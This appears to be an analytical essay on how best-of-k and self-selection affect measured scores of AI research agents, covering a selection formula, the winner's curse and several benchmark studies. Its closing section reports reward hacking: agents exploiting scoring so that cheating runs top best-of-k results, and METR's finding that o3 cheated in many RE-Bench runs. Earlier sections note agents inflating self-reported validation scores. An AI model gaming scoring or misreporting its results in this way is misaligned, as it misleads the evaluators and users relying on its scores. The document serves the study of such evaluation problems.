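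A real user could also restart an agent many times, and a laboratory can run many copies of a model at once. METR expected larger total budgets to bring meaningfully higher scores, though the gains from independent restarts eventually level off. On tasks where the agent can see its score, comparing 16 finished programs takes almost no work, provided that the agent did not cheat to get its scores. METR checked some of DeepSeek-V3's runs by hand and found no cheating. For these tasks, the best-of-k score is close to what a user with that budget would get, which makes it a sensible figure to report in a safety test.

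The weak point is the choice of run length. METR had no separate practice tasks for RE-Bench, so it could do little to tune its setup without tuning it to the test. Trying several run lengths and keeping the best also selects a maximum, which slightly favours the agent because the experts had no such choice. METR did record the experts' two-hour scores, so it could give people a choice of how to split their time as well, by comparing the best of four experts at two hours with one expert at eight. That comparison would be imperfect, because METR had asked the experts to do well at both two and eight hours, and some may have compromised between quick gains and a slower, better plan.

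For recent models, the greater risk is tuning the run length too little. Google DeepMind followed the earlier method and gave Gemini 3 Pro two-hour runs, and its report describes no test of other lengths. The best length depends on how long an agent can keep making progress, which has increased a great deal since early 2025. The newest agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment made real gains in single runs of five days. For an agent like that, splitting 32 hours into 16 two-hour runs could lower the score, because two hours is too short for slower, more ambitious approaches. To measure what such an agent can do in 32 hours, an evaluator should include at least a few 32-hour runs.

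## How much of the best score survives imperfect selection

A user who runs an agent 16 times and picks one run by an imperfect signal, such as a validation score, usually gets less than the best-of-16 score but more than the mean. If signals and true scores follow a joint normal distribution, the share of the gain over the mean that the user keeps equals the correlation between the two.

### The selection formula

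Suppose an agent's true scores on a task have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chooser can't see them, but sees a signal for each run and takes the run with the highest one. Let ρ be the correlation between signal and true score, so that ρ = 1 means a perfect signal and ρ = 0 a useless one. If the two are jointly normal, the chosen run's expected true score is

$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\, m(k)$$

where m(k) is the expected highest of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It equals 0.56, 1.03, 1.42 and 1.77 for k = 2, 4, 8 and 16.

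Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof. Rescale the signal to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call it S. A run's true score X then splits into two parts:

$$X = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\, S + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; Z$$

Z is the part of the true score that can't be predicted from the signal. It has mean 0 and is independent of S. The chooser looks only at the signals, so the chosen run's Z still averages 0. Its S is the highest of k signals, which averages m(k). Putting these averages into the equation gives the formula.

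With a perfect signal, the formula gives the best-of-k score, μ + σm(k). The gain over the mean is ρσm(k) for the imperfect chooser and σm(k) for the perfect one, so the ratio of the first to the second is ρ for every k above 1. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) state the result in this form in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*. The selection gap is the difference between the two gains, (1 − ρ)σm(k). *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits a more general version of the result to the statisticians David and Galambos, who published it in 1974.

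Take an agent with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the RE-Bench scale (invented numbers). The expected true score of the chosen run is:

| Runs | ρ = 1 (oracle) | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.435 | 0.385 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.609 | 0.547 | 0.454 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.727 | 0.642 | 0.514 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.830 | 0.724 | 0.565 | 0.300 |

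An evaluator would report 0.83 for best-of-16, but a user whose selection signal has a correlation of 0.5 gets 0.565, which is less than perfect selection gives with four runs.

More runs are a poor substitute for a better signal, because m(k) grows slowly. At ρ = 0.5, a user needs about 32 runs to match a perfect choice among four, and about 2,900 to match a perfect choice among 16. Reddy and Karmakar also derive an approximation for the number of runs needed, k to the power 1/ρ², but it holds only for very large k. For k = 4 and k = 16, it gives 256 and 65,536 runs, and they found that it overstates the requirement by 8 to 24 times at these sizes.

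When the selection signal is weak, the outcome is also almost as unpredictable as that of a single run. In the example with 16 runs and ρ = 0.5, the chosen run's true score has a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.30 for a single run. About one time in six, the chosen program's true score is below the single-run mean.

### The winner's curse

The winner's signal is, on average, much higher than its true score. Suppose the signal is the true score plus independent noise. For ρ to be 0.5, the noise must have a standard deviation of 0.52, which gives the signals a standard deviation of 0.6, twice that of the true scores. The highest of 16 signals then averages 0.3 + 0.6 × 1.77, or about 1.36. A user who treats this signal as the true score will think that the program beats the human expert's solution, which scores 1, although the program's true score averages 0.565.

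This happens even though no single signal is biased. A run can get a high signal because its program is good or because the noise was favourable, and the highest of 16 usually benefits from both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes selection as acting on quality and noise in proportion to their variances. In the example these are 0.09 and 0.27, so only a quarter of the winner's lead over the mean comes from quality.

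Economists know this problem from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reviews some of the evidence. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In auction experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money. Similarly, a user who picks the best-looking of an agent's runs tends to overestimate it by more when there are more runs to pick from. In the example, the winning run's signal is too high by 0.25 on average with two runs and by 0.79 with 16.

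*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens to anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. One of its examples has three options and unbiased estimates whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the three true values are equal, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If they are one unit apart, it is too high by 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three units apart, the average error falls to 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the example's original figures, which were too low (0.22 instead of 0.54 for values one unit apart).

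When the three options are equally good, the disappointment is at its largest but the selection gap is zero, so a disappointing winner doesn't prove that the user chose badly. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from the loss due to picking the wrong option, and argues that the best correction depends on which of them matters to the decision-maker. In the 16-run example, the error in the estimate is 0.79 and the loss from picking the wrong option is 0.265.

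Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy shrinks each estimate towards the mean by an amount that reflects its noise. In the example, this keeps a quarter of the winner's lead over the mean, which lowers its estimate from 1.36 to 0.565. The method requires a decent guess at μ and ρ. Testing the winner again on fresh data is simpler and doesn't need either.

Shrinking every signal by the same factor corrects the user's expectations but doesn't change the choice, because the signals stay in the same order. Shrinking by different amounts can improve the choice when some signals are noisier than others. If one run checked its program on 200 examples and another on 20,000, the first is more likely to get an extreme score by luck, so its score should shrink more.

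Selection often starts before the user compares any runs. In FML-bench, for example, the software picks the best of 100 validation scores within each run, so the best of 16 runs is selected from 1,600 scores. Many of the programs behind those scores are small variations on each other, so the winner's curse is milder than it would be for 1,600 independent draws, but worse than for 16.

### What signal a task provides

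On most RE-Bench tasks, in ResearchGym and in the NanoGPT speedrun, the agent can run the scoring function itself. If the score is repeatable and no run has cheated, ρ is close to 1 and the user in the example gets nearly all of the 0.83. Few kinds of work can be checked this well. Reddy and Karmakar say a good check must be accurate, much easier than producing the work, and hard to fool even for a system trained to fool it. They argue that only formal domains such as mathematical proof, program execution and games currently meet all three requirements. Making a program faster comes close, because anyone can time it.

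Many other tasks have only a noisy proxy. MLE-bench and FML-bench agents have validation scores, a programmer has tests that cover some of the possible inputs, and a researcher may have a small training run that stands in for a large one. If the noise is independent of the true score and has standard deviation s, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

so ρ depends on the agent as well as on the proxy. With noise of 0.1, ρ is 0.95 for an agent whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, but 0.45 for one whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The same validation set can therefore be a good guide to an erratic agent's runs and a poor guide to a consistent agent's. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on robots that choose among possible actions, derives the gain in this form. The consistent agent's user also has less to lose, because the runs hardly differ.

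Some tasks have no score available when the user has to choose among candidates. Examples include RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment, choosing a research question, and deciding which of several plans deserves an expensive training run. The user can ask another language model to judge the candidates, but its judgments are a noisy and possibly weak proxy for their quality.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested selection by an LLM judge, GPT-5, on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, yet choosing by them captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have given. This happened because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. The judge's scores reflected which prompts drew better answers, but that doesn't help anyone choose among four answers to the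 same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27.

The ρ in the formula must therefore be the correlation among runs of the same task. Measured this way, it predicted the results fairly well in a comparison of five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of the gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
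| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The agreement is better than I expected for scores that aren't normally distributed, though five judges are a small sample. Jiang and colleagues found a looser relationship for video-generation models, where correlation explained about 63% of the variation in the share captured. On their test of physical realism, going from four candidates to 16 raised the best candidate's score by 9.23 points, but the automatic scores they tried weren't reliable for picking out the better videos.

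Obviously bad candidates can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured share from 21% to 67%. Crashed runs could similarly inflate the results of a judge of agents' work. Avoiding crashed runs is useful, but most users can do that without a judge. They need help choosing among the runs that worked.

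When asked to score answers, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. Asking it instead which of two answers was better raised the captured share from 21% to 61% when there were two candidates. A stricter test with four candidates and a limited budget showed no such benefit.

### Where the formula fails

*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) shows that, for any distribution, the gain over a random pick equals the gain from a perfect choice minus the loss from choosing imperfectly. Only the size of that loss, a fraction 1 − ρ of the gain from a perfect choice, depends on the normal model.

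Agents' scores are often far from normal, with many failures and a few big successes. Selection depends only on the order of the signals, while ρ measures how well a straight line fits all the scores, so ρ can overstate or understate how well selection works. In Reddy and Karmakar's test on small synthetic programs, a learned scoring model with ρ of about 0.50 reached only 0.32 of the score that a perfect check reached with 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had a ρ of only about 0.12 but reached 0.74 with 32 candidates. These ratios compare whole scores, not gains over the mean, so a random pick would already have achieved part of the 0.74. Reddy and Karmakar predicted the language model judges' results much better, with a median error of about 4%, by using a rank correlation and the actual distribution of true scores.

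Tasks scored pass or fail are the extreme case. Suppose a run succeeds with probability p, and a checker accepts good runs with probability τ and bad ones with probability f, the setting that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses. If runs and checks are independent and the user takes any accepted run, the chance of getting a good one is

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

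where s is the chance that the checker accepts a run. Let p be 10%, τ 90% and f 10%. With 16 runs, the user gets a good one 48% of the time, while pass@16 is 81%. More runs can't raise the 48% above 50%, because half of all accepted runs are bad. The normal formula has no such ceiling.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about programs that pass incomplete tests. They found that if accepting a wrong program carries a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below 10. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of a checker's mistakes, using 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions. A perfect checker found a correct answer to 77.2% of the questions. Reversing 10% of its verdicts at random cut this to 53.1%, and reversing 30% cut it to 28.7%. Reversing half, which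 is no better than picking answers at random, gave 21.1%. A 10% error rate has such a large effect because wrong answers outnumber right ones on hard questions. If two of the 32 answers are right, a checker with that error rate will on average accept 1.8 right answers and three wrong ones.

Because all the runs come from the same model, they may also make the same mistake in how they test themselves. If the mistake raises every run's signal equally, the choice of run doesn't change, though the winner's signal becomes even more misleading. But a shared mistake can also change the choice. Suppose the hidden test data come from a later year than the training data, and every run validates on a random sample of the training data. The validation scores will then favour programs that fit the old data too closely, and more runs won't correct this.

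Checking each run several times may not help much either, because checks of the same program tend to repeat the same errors. In the example with ρ = 0.5, averaging four checks would raise ρ to 0.76 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.59 if half of the noise variance came from errors shared by all four checks.

The formula also fails when a signal is least reliable among the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that picking the best of k depends mainly on how the signal behaves in the top 1/k of scores. With 64 candidates, about half of winners come from the top 1%, so selection can be poor even when the signal is accurate on average.

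Gui and colleagues analysed what happens as k grows, assuming that true scores have an upper limit and that the noise is independent of them. With normal noise, the winner's true score keeps rising towards the limit. With Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, it levels off below the limit. If very large errors are more common still, the winner's true score eventually falls back to the mean, because an extreme signal then almost always comes from an extreme error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had proved a similar result for choosing any candidate whose signal exceeds a high threshold.

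Selection can do worse than a random pick if the noise is largest for the worst candidates. This could easily happen with research agents, for example if buggy programs have erratic validation scores. The highest validation score then tends to belong to a bad program that scored well by chance.

Such failures seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested learned scoring models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few cases in which a larger k made the result worse. However, all of them were in code generation, the closest of the five to machine learning research. Reddy and Karmakar saw the true score clearly decline in their smallest programming test, but only beyond about 512 candidates, and in a larger version it levelled off instead. A severe decline is therefore unlikely for a user choosing among 16 finished runs, but it may be a risk for an agent that compares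 thousands of programs within a run. A signal that worked well on 16 candidates provides little evidence about how it will work on thousands.

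## What happens when agents choose their own best attempt

Agents that choose their own final submission on MLE-bench often pass over a better program they already wrote. Toledo and colleagues measured this gap in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025). *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rates of the Toledo team's agents by 9 to 13 percentage points. For comparison, o1-preview's medal rate rose by about 17 points with eight attempts instead of one under oracle selection.

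Hambardzumyan and colleagues list several ways a validation score can mislead. An agent that reports its own score can find ways to inflate it, and a bug in its scoring code can inflate it by accident. If each program uses a different random split of the data, some get an easy one. A long search that keeps using the same validation data may also overfit that data.

### A common hidden test for every program

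Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a system called AIRA2 partly to fix this. It runs eight agents in parallel, each with its own GPU, and stores their programs in a shared database. An agent writes a new program by changing a high-scoring one or combining two. A misleading score therefore harms both the choice of which programs to build on and the choice of which to submit.

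The software randomly splits the labelled data once, before the search starts. The agents train on 80% of it. The software uses another 10% to compute the scores that guide the search, and keeps the last 10% for the final choice. When an agent finishes a program, the software scores it in a separate container and returns only the score that guides the search. The agents never see the labels in either 10% portion. When time runs out, the system submits the program that did best on the last 10%. The agents don't retrain that program on the full set, so a fifth of the labelled data is never used for training.

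The test covered 30 MLE-bench contests, with three runs of each. The figures below are average percentiles, meaning the share of human entrants that the agent's submission would beat:

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent attempts, eight GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
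| Shared search, one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a benefit of 13.0 percentile points from the hidden split after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The benefit is slightly larger, at 15.0 and 19.7 points, when calculated from the averages in their results table. Both sets of figures show a large benefit, which grows with time because agents that score their own programs stop improving.

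Much of the drop in performance seems to come from very bad submissions. After 24 hours, agents that scored their own programs won gold medals almost as often as agents in the full system (30.7% against 32.2% of runs). But they won a medal of any kind much less often (46.5% against 57.8%), and their average percentile was far lower.

The scoring method also changed which programs the agents wrote, so the 13 points are not a selection gap. The selection gap with the hidden split was about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72 hours.

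### Noise or memorised data

Earlier work found that an agent's test results peak and then decline during a long search, and attributed the decline to overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points out that an agent that queries the same validation data many times could tune its program to those examples, which makes this explanation plausible.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the decline when agents scored their own programs, and it disappeared with the hidden split. They then checked for memorisation by choosing the final program with the same scores that had guided the search. Programs chosen this way kept improving on the test data as the search went on, and they did almost as well as programs chosen with the untouched 10%. They should have got worse if the search had been fitting the quirks of the data behind those scores. The researchers conclude that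 the earlier decline was caused by noisy evaluation, not memorisation.

The experiment is good evidence that agents weren't memorising the fixed split. It is less clear what went wrong before, because the new method fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents all at once. "Noise" here also has to include errors that aren't random, such as a bug in one agent's evaluation code that produced perfect validation scores whatever the data. After that, no correctly evaluated program could overtake the buggy one, and averaging over more splits would not have helped.

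A result from ordinary model tuning also suggests that validation data can remain reliable after a lot of reuse. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), a tuning program searched pools of 8 to about 60 agent-written components on 18 datasets, with 200 trials each time. Larger pools gave better results on all four summary measures, with no sign of overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

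### Independent attempts level off

AIRA2 also tests best-of-k directly. In one version, the eight agents shared nothing and started afresh after every program, and the system submitted the program that scored best on the hidden split. This version improved quickly but levelled off after about nine hours. Between 24 and 72 hours it gained 1.2 percentile points, while the full system gained 4.2.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that this version in effect wasted seven of its eight GPUs, because a shared search on one GPU eventually reached the same level. That is a little harsh, because the waste came in the last 63 hours. In the first nine hours, the eight GPUs used 72 GPU-hours, the same as one GPU uses in 72 hours, and the independent attempts were about as efficient as the single-GPU search and eight times as fast.

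The selection formula predicts some levelling off, since the expected best of k grows slowly as k increases, even with perfect selection. A search that shares results between attempts can also raise the average quality of new programs, which independent restarts can't do.

### One long session or many short runs

Sharing results made less difference in a later experiment with one GPU. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents based on the open-weight model GLM 5.2 a total of 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench contests. They compared five ways of using the time. The first was a series of independent runs of up to six hours each, in which the agent designed its own validation test and reported a score. In the next three, each new run started from an earlier program, which was either the latest, the best so far, or one picked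 by UCB1, a rule that balances good scores against unexplored options. The fifth was a single 24-hour session in which the agent could submit as many programs as it liked.

They graded the same programs under both self-selection and oracle selection:

| Use of the 24 hours | Self-selected percentile | Oracle percentile | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Start from UCB1's pick | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
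| Start from the best so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Start from the latest | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

A user would get 5.1 percentile points more from the long session than from independent runs (95% interval 1.3 to 9.0), and a medal in 11.9 percentage points more of the contests. Almost all of this advantage comes from selection. The best programs were about equally good, so an evaluator who looked only at the oracle column would miss the difference.

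A small selection gap doesn't by itself mean a better result. Starting each run from the latest program gives a gap of only 2.2, but the user gets about the same result as from independent runs. When candidates are small variations on each other, the best one is only slightly better than the rest, so a poor choice loses little. For example, when agents had to train a model in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 tested several versions of its model on held-out tasks and submitted the one from step 98 instead of the final one from step 111. Opus 5 simply submitted its last version, and the difference between their results was within the noise.

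Other experiments suggest that long runs can beat shorter ones even without a selection problem. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to divide a fixed time limit, one full-length run or two half-length runs, on five tasks from *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks from the company Mercor. Agents with two runs submitted the one that did better on the cases they could see. The experiment comprised 1,440 runs with two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Scores go from 0 for the starting program to 100 for an estimate of what is achievable.

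A single full-length run beat the agent's choice between two half-length runs by 5.7 points. One half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full-length run, and letting the agent choose between two raised the score by 4.0 points. If the agent had always chosen the better run, it would still have scored 3.4 points less than the full-length run. The gap was largest, about 13 points, on the one machine learning task where the agent had to train a language model. On two other tasks, the two approaches roughly tied.

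Running out of time was only part of the reason the short runs scored lower. Opus 5.5 also plans its work around the time limit it is given. On an aircraft design task, it scored 14.3 points higher with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour limit, even though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours.

### About half of the possible gain

The size of a selection gap depends on how much the runs vary, so it's hard to compare between benchmarks. The share of the possible gain that self-selection achieves is easier to compare. In the experiment by Brilliantov and colleagues, a single short run averaged the 55.2nd percentile, as a random choice would. Over 24 hours, self-selection raised this to 64.2 and oracle selection to 71.0, so selecting by the agent's own scores achieved about 57% of the possible gain. Over 12 hours, the figures were 62.6 and 68.0, or about 58%. These shares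 are approximate because the procedure for filling the time budget discarded some long runs.

Cole and colleagues found a similar result on OWE-Bench with 14 models and eight attempts per task. On the 21 tasks where they could score the visible cases, a random attempt averaged 25.8 points, the attempt with the best visible score averaged 32.2, and the best attempt averaged 38.0. Choosing by visible score therefore captured 52% of the possible gain over a random attempt, and this share stayed between 52% and 57% for every number of attempts from two to eight. This fits the normal selection formula with a correlation of about 0.55 between visible and true scores.

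On OWE-Bench's five machine learning tasks with usable visible scores, the average share was 71%, but it varied enormously:

| Task | Share of the possible gain captured |
|---|---|
| Speed up attention over a compressed cache | 100% |
| Train a language model on chess puzzles | 99% |
| Train a small model to draft text for a larger one | 97% |
| Extend a language model to longer texts | 77% |
| Detect faults in unfamiliar machines | 0% |

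On the first three tasks, the visible and hidden cases come from the same source, and the same program scores every attempt. On the last task, every submission got a perfect score on the visible machines, so the score could not help predict which submissions would work on new ones. An average of 71% would not represent either kind of task well.

Agents may not always do as well as these shares imply, because Cole and colleagues computed the visible scores themselves, which an agent can't do directly on some tasks. They also had each model forecast the hidden score of each of its runs from the run's log. Choosing by forecast captured 41% of the possible gain, compared with 50% when choosing by visible score on the same attempts. The forecasts were 21 points too high on average.

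On the other hand, measured gaps somewhat exaggerate the loss, because the winner's curse also applies to the oracle's choice. Cole and colleagues tested this on a task about designing concrete buildings. On 16 new buildings, the programs chosen by visible score did slightly better than those the oracle had chosen using the original hidden cases, so some of the oracle's apparent advantage did not carry over.

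### More sessions can widen the gap

Running three long sessions and keeping the best had no clear benefit to the user over running one when Brilliantov and colleagues tried it on 14 harder contests. The three sessions shared one GPU for 24 hours. The oracle percentile rose from 69.3 to 71.8, but the self-selected percentile rose only from 66.5 to 67.8. The self-selected medal rate fell from 55.7% to 52.4%, though this could easily be chance, since the 95% intervals overlap heavily (48.2% to 62.9% for one session, 42.8% to 61.9% for three).

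The pattern was stronger in a 12-hour version in which the agents also got reminders of the time. Going from one session to three raised the oracle percentile by 7.2 points, from 63.2 to 70.4, and the self-selected percentile by 0.9, from 58.8 to 59.8. The selection gap grew from 4.3 points to 10.6. Reporting only the best of all submissions would have shown a large improvement from the extra sessions, but a user relying on the agent's own choice would have received almost none of it.

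When the three sessions could send each other messages, the self-selected medal rate with 24 hours fell to 33.3%, although the sessions had produced medal-winning submissions in 53.0% of cases. The drop compared with a single session is too large to be chance, but it was much smaller in the 12-hour version. AIRA2's agents gained a lot from sharing. One possible reason for the difference is that every program in their database had a score from the same hidden test, whereas Brilliantov and colleagues' agents had only each other's messages and their own validation scores. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

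### Attempts to narrow the gap

Brilliantov and colleagues also tested three remedies for the selection gap between independent runs, with 12 hours per contest:

| Remedy | Self-selected percentile | Oracle percentile | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Common starting program | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Common hidden split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

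The strict instructions told agents how to validate their programs without leaking information from the validation data into training. These instructions were the only remedy with a higher self-selected score than doing nothing, but the difference of about one point is well within the noise.

For the second remedy, an initial run built a simple program with a careful validation test, and all later runs started from that program. This remedy more than halved the gap, mainly by making the best program worse, and left the user slightly worse off than with no remedy.

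The hidden split resembles AIRA2's. The software holds back part of the training data and hides its labels from the agents. This narrowed the gap by only about a point and didn't improve the submission. Brilliantov and colleagues also consider it impractical, because a person has to prepare the split for each contest. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept this work as a one-time job and expect that agents could eventually do it.

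Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because independent runs each design their own validation test, which puts their scores on different scales. An attempt that scores 0.91 on one run's split may be worse than one that scores 0.90 on another's. In a long session, the agent tends to reuse one test, so its scores are comparable. This would explain the session's small gap, but they haven't tested the hypothesis.

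Brilliantov and colleagues' own results only weakly support the idea that different scales are the main problem. If they were, a common hidden split should have removed most of the gap, but 4.5 of the 5.4 points remained. The common starting program did reduce the gap, but it also made the runs more alike, which would shrink the gap even if the scores were no more comparable. The intervals are wide, and the researchers say their experiment is too small for strong conclusions.

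The contrast with AIRA2's 13-point gain can be explained by how each system uses validation scores. Independent runs use them only to choose the final program, so a better score can improve only that choice. AIRA2 uses them throughout to decide which programs to develop, so errors accumulate. With a common hidden split, both systems ended up about 4 points from the oracle, and ordinary noise in a finite validation set may account for much of that gap.

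Telling agents to check their work more carefully doesn't seem to help much either. Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two OWE-Bench tasks another hour. Some agents got a neutral instruction, and others had to compare every change with their current submission and keep that submission unless the new version did better. The second group left their submission unchanged more often (18% against 3%) but scored no better. When the extra hour made a program worse, its score on the visible cases had stayed level or risen nearly nine times out of ten, so more checks against those cases could not have caught the problem.

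### Kaggle contests are a favourable case

In these studies, choosing an attempt by its validation score is worthwhile but falls well short of always picking the best one. Most of the evidence comes from contests, where validation is easier and gives a better signal than in most research. A Kaggle contest has one agreed measure of success and plenty of labelled examples. MLE-bench often makes its hidden test set by holding back some of the original training data, so an agent can imitate the test by holding back some more.

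Research results often have to hold under conditions that the available data don't cover. This is true of OWE-Bench's fault detection task and its task of filling cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions. On the cloud-gap task, choosing attempts by visible score captured only 9% of the possible gain. Across the benchmark's 21 tasks, visible scores tended to be less useful for choosing between attempts when they overstated hidden performance more (a rank correlation of −0.81).

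A single score can also miss the property that matters. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the fire component of an ecosystem model. Choosing the version with the highest overall score would have broken the model's behaviour in northern forests, while another version, whose score was within noise of the highest, preserved it.

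An agent may also misunderstand the task and build the same misunderstanding into its check. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to model how people form words from a stock of letters. The agent assumed that each letter appeared only once in the stock, when letters could repeat. Its own validation gave the model a strong score, but the model produced valid output in only 1 of 900 simulations. Restarting the agent might produce a correct model, but a check with this flaw would not help identify it.

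### Choosing before there is a score

Researchers also have to make choices before they can measure anything, such as which data to use for an expensive training run. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make this kind of choice. An agent gets a pool of example transcripts, four hours and one GPU. It must pick five separate groups of transcripts, equal in size, and rank them by how much each would improve a small language model, Qwen3-4B. It can analyse the data and run the model but can't train the model. Zhang and colleagues then train a fresh copy of the model on each group and test it.

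Six agents did this for a tool-use task and ten did it for a task about solving problems in a computer terminal, with three runs per agent on each task. Six agents attempted both tasks, and none of them put the best group first in every run. GPT-6 Astra came closest, putting it first in all three tool-use runs but only one of the three terminal runs.

Across all agents, the group the agent ranked first was the best in 7 of 18 runs on tool use and 6 of 30 on the terminal task. Random guessing among five groups would be right a fifth of the time, so the agents did no better than chance on the terminal task. For three of the ten agents, the group they ranked last did better on average than the one they ranked first.

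Noise in the outcomes explains part of this. The groups often differed by only a point or two, and results for randomly chosen data varied by about a point between repeats, so even a perfect judge would sometimes have missed the group with the highest measured score. But the agents also had an advantage over a user comparing finished runs, because they built the groups themselves and could deliberately make the last one bad, as some did.

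The agents' methods show how little information they had. Nearly all of them looked at similar features, such as transcript length, whether the task was completed, and how well the small model already predicted the text, but they disagreed about what these features meant. In one terminal run, DeepSeek V4 Pro favoured examples that the model predicted badly, presumably because it had more to learn from them, while Kimi K3 favoured examples that the model predicted well. Astra judged quality differently in each of its three terminal runs.

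The practical benefit was correspondingly small. Training on an agent's first choice instead of random data raised tool-use accuracy by 0.35 to 1.78 percentage points, from a base of 34.75%. On the terminal task, the change ranged from a loss of 0.55 points to a gain of 0.99. A user would still have to train and test all five models to find out which of the five groups was best, and a good prediction was supposed to make that unnecessary.

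## When the top-scoring run is a cheat

An agent can also get a high score by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended work. If a successful cheat outscores all honest work, the top run is a cheat whenever at least one of the k runs is. The pass@k formula gives the chance of this if you count successful cheats instead of successes. If 5% of runs cheat successfully, the top run is a cheat 19% of the time with four runs, 56% with 16, and 96% with 64.

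Cheats affect single-run scores much less than best-of-k scores. In the earlier example, the agent's honest runs have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the RE-Bench scale. If 5% of its runs are cheats that each record a score of 3, the median rises from 0.30 to 0.32 and the mean to 0.44, while the expected best of 16 rises from 0.83 to 2.05. Evaluators compute best-of-k scores from recorded scores, so they have to find the cheats first to get the highest true score.

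A single cheating run can also distort the mean when scores have no upper limit. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that speed up kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Some early runs reported invalid speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. If 15 runs each double the speed and a sixteenth reports a 1,000-fold speed-up, the mean is about 64 and the median is still 2. The median becomes unreliable only when about half of the runs cheat, which happens on some tasks.

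Selection doesn't favour cheats if they can't outscore honest work. On a task scored pass or fail, an honest success and a successful cheat get the same score. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose among several candidates as the agent worked. A judge flagged 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking, and the rate was about the same with selection (0.7%) as without it (0.9%). Cheats can still inflate pass@k on tasks the agent can't do honestly. If 5% of attempts cheated successfully on such a task, pass@16 would be 56%.

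### What METR found with o3

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated or tried to in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, and in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that the rates may differ because agents on RE-Bench can see the whole scoring function, though RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the scaffolds differed.

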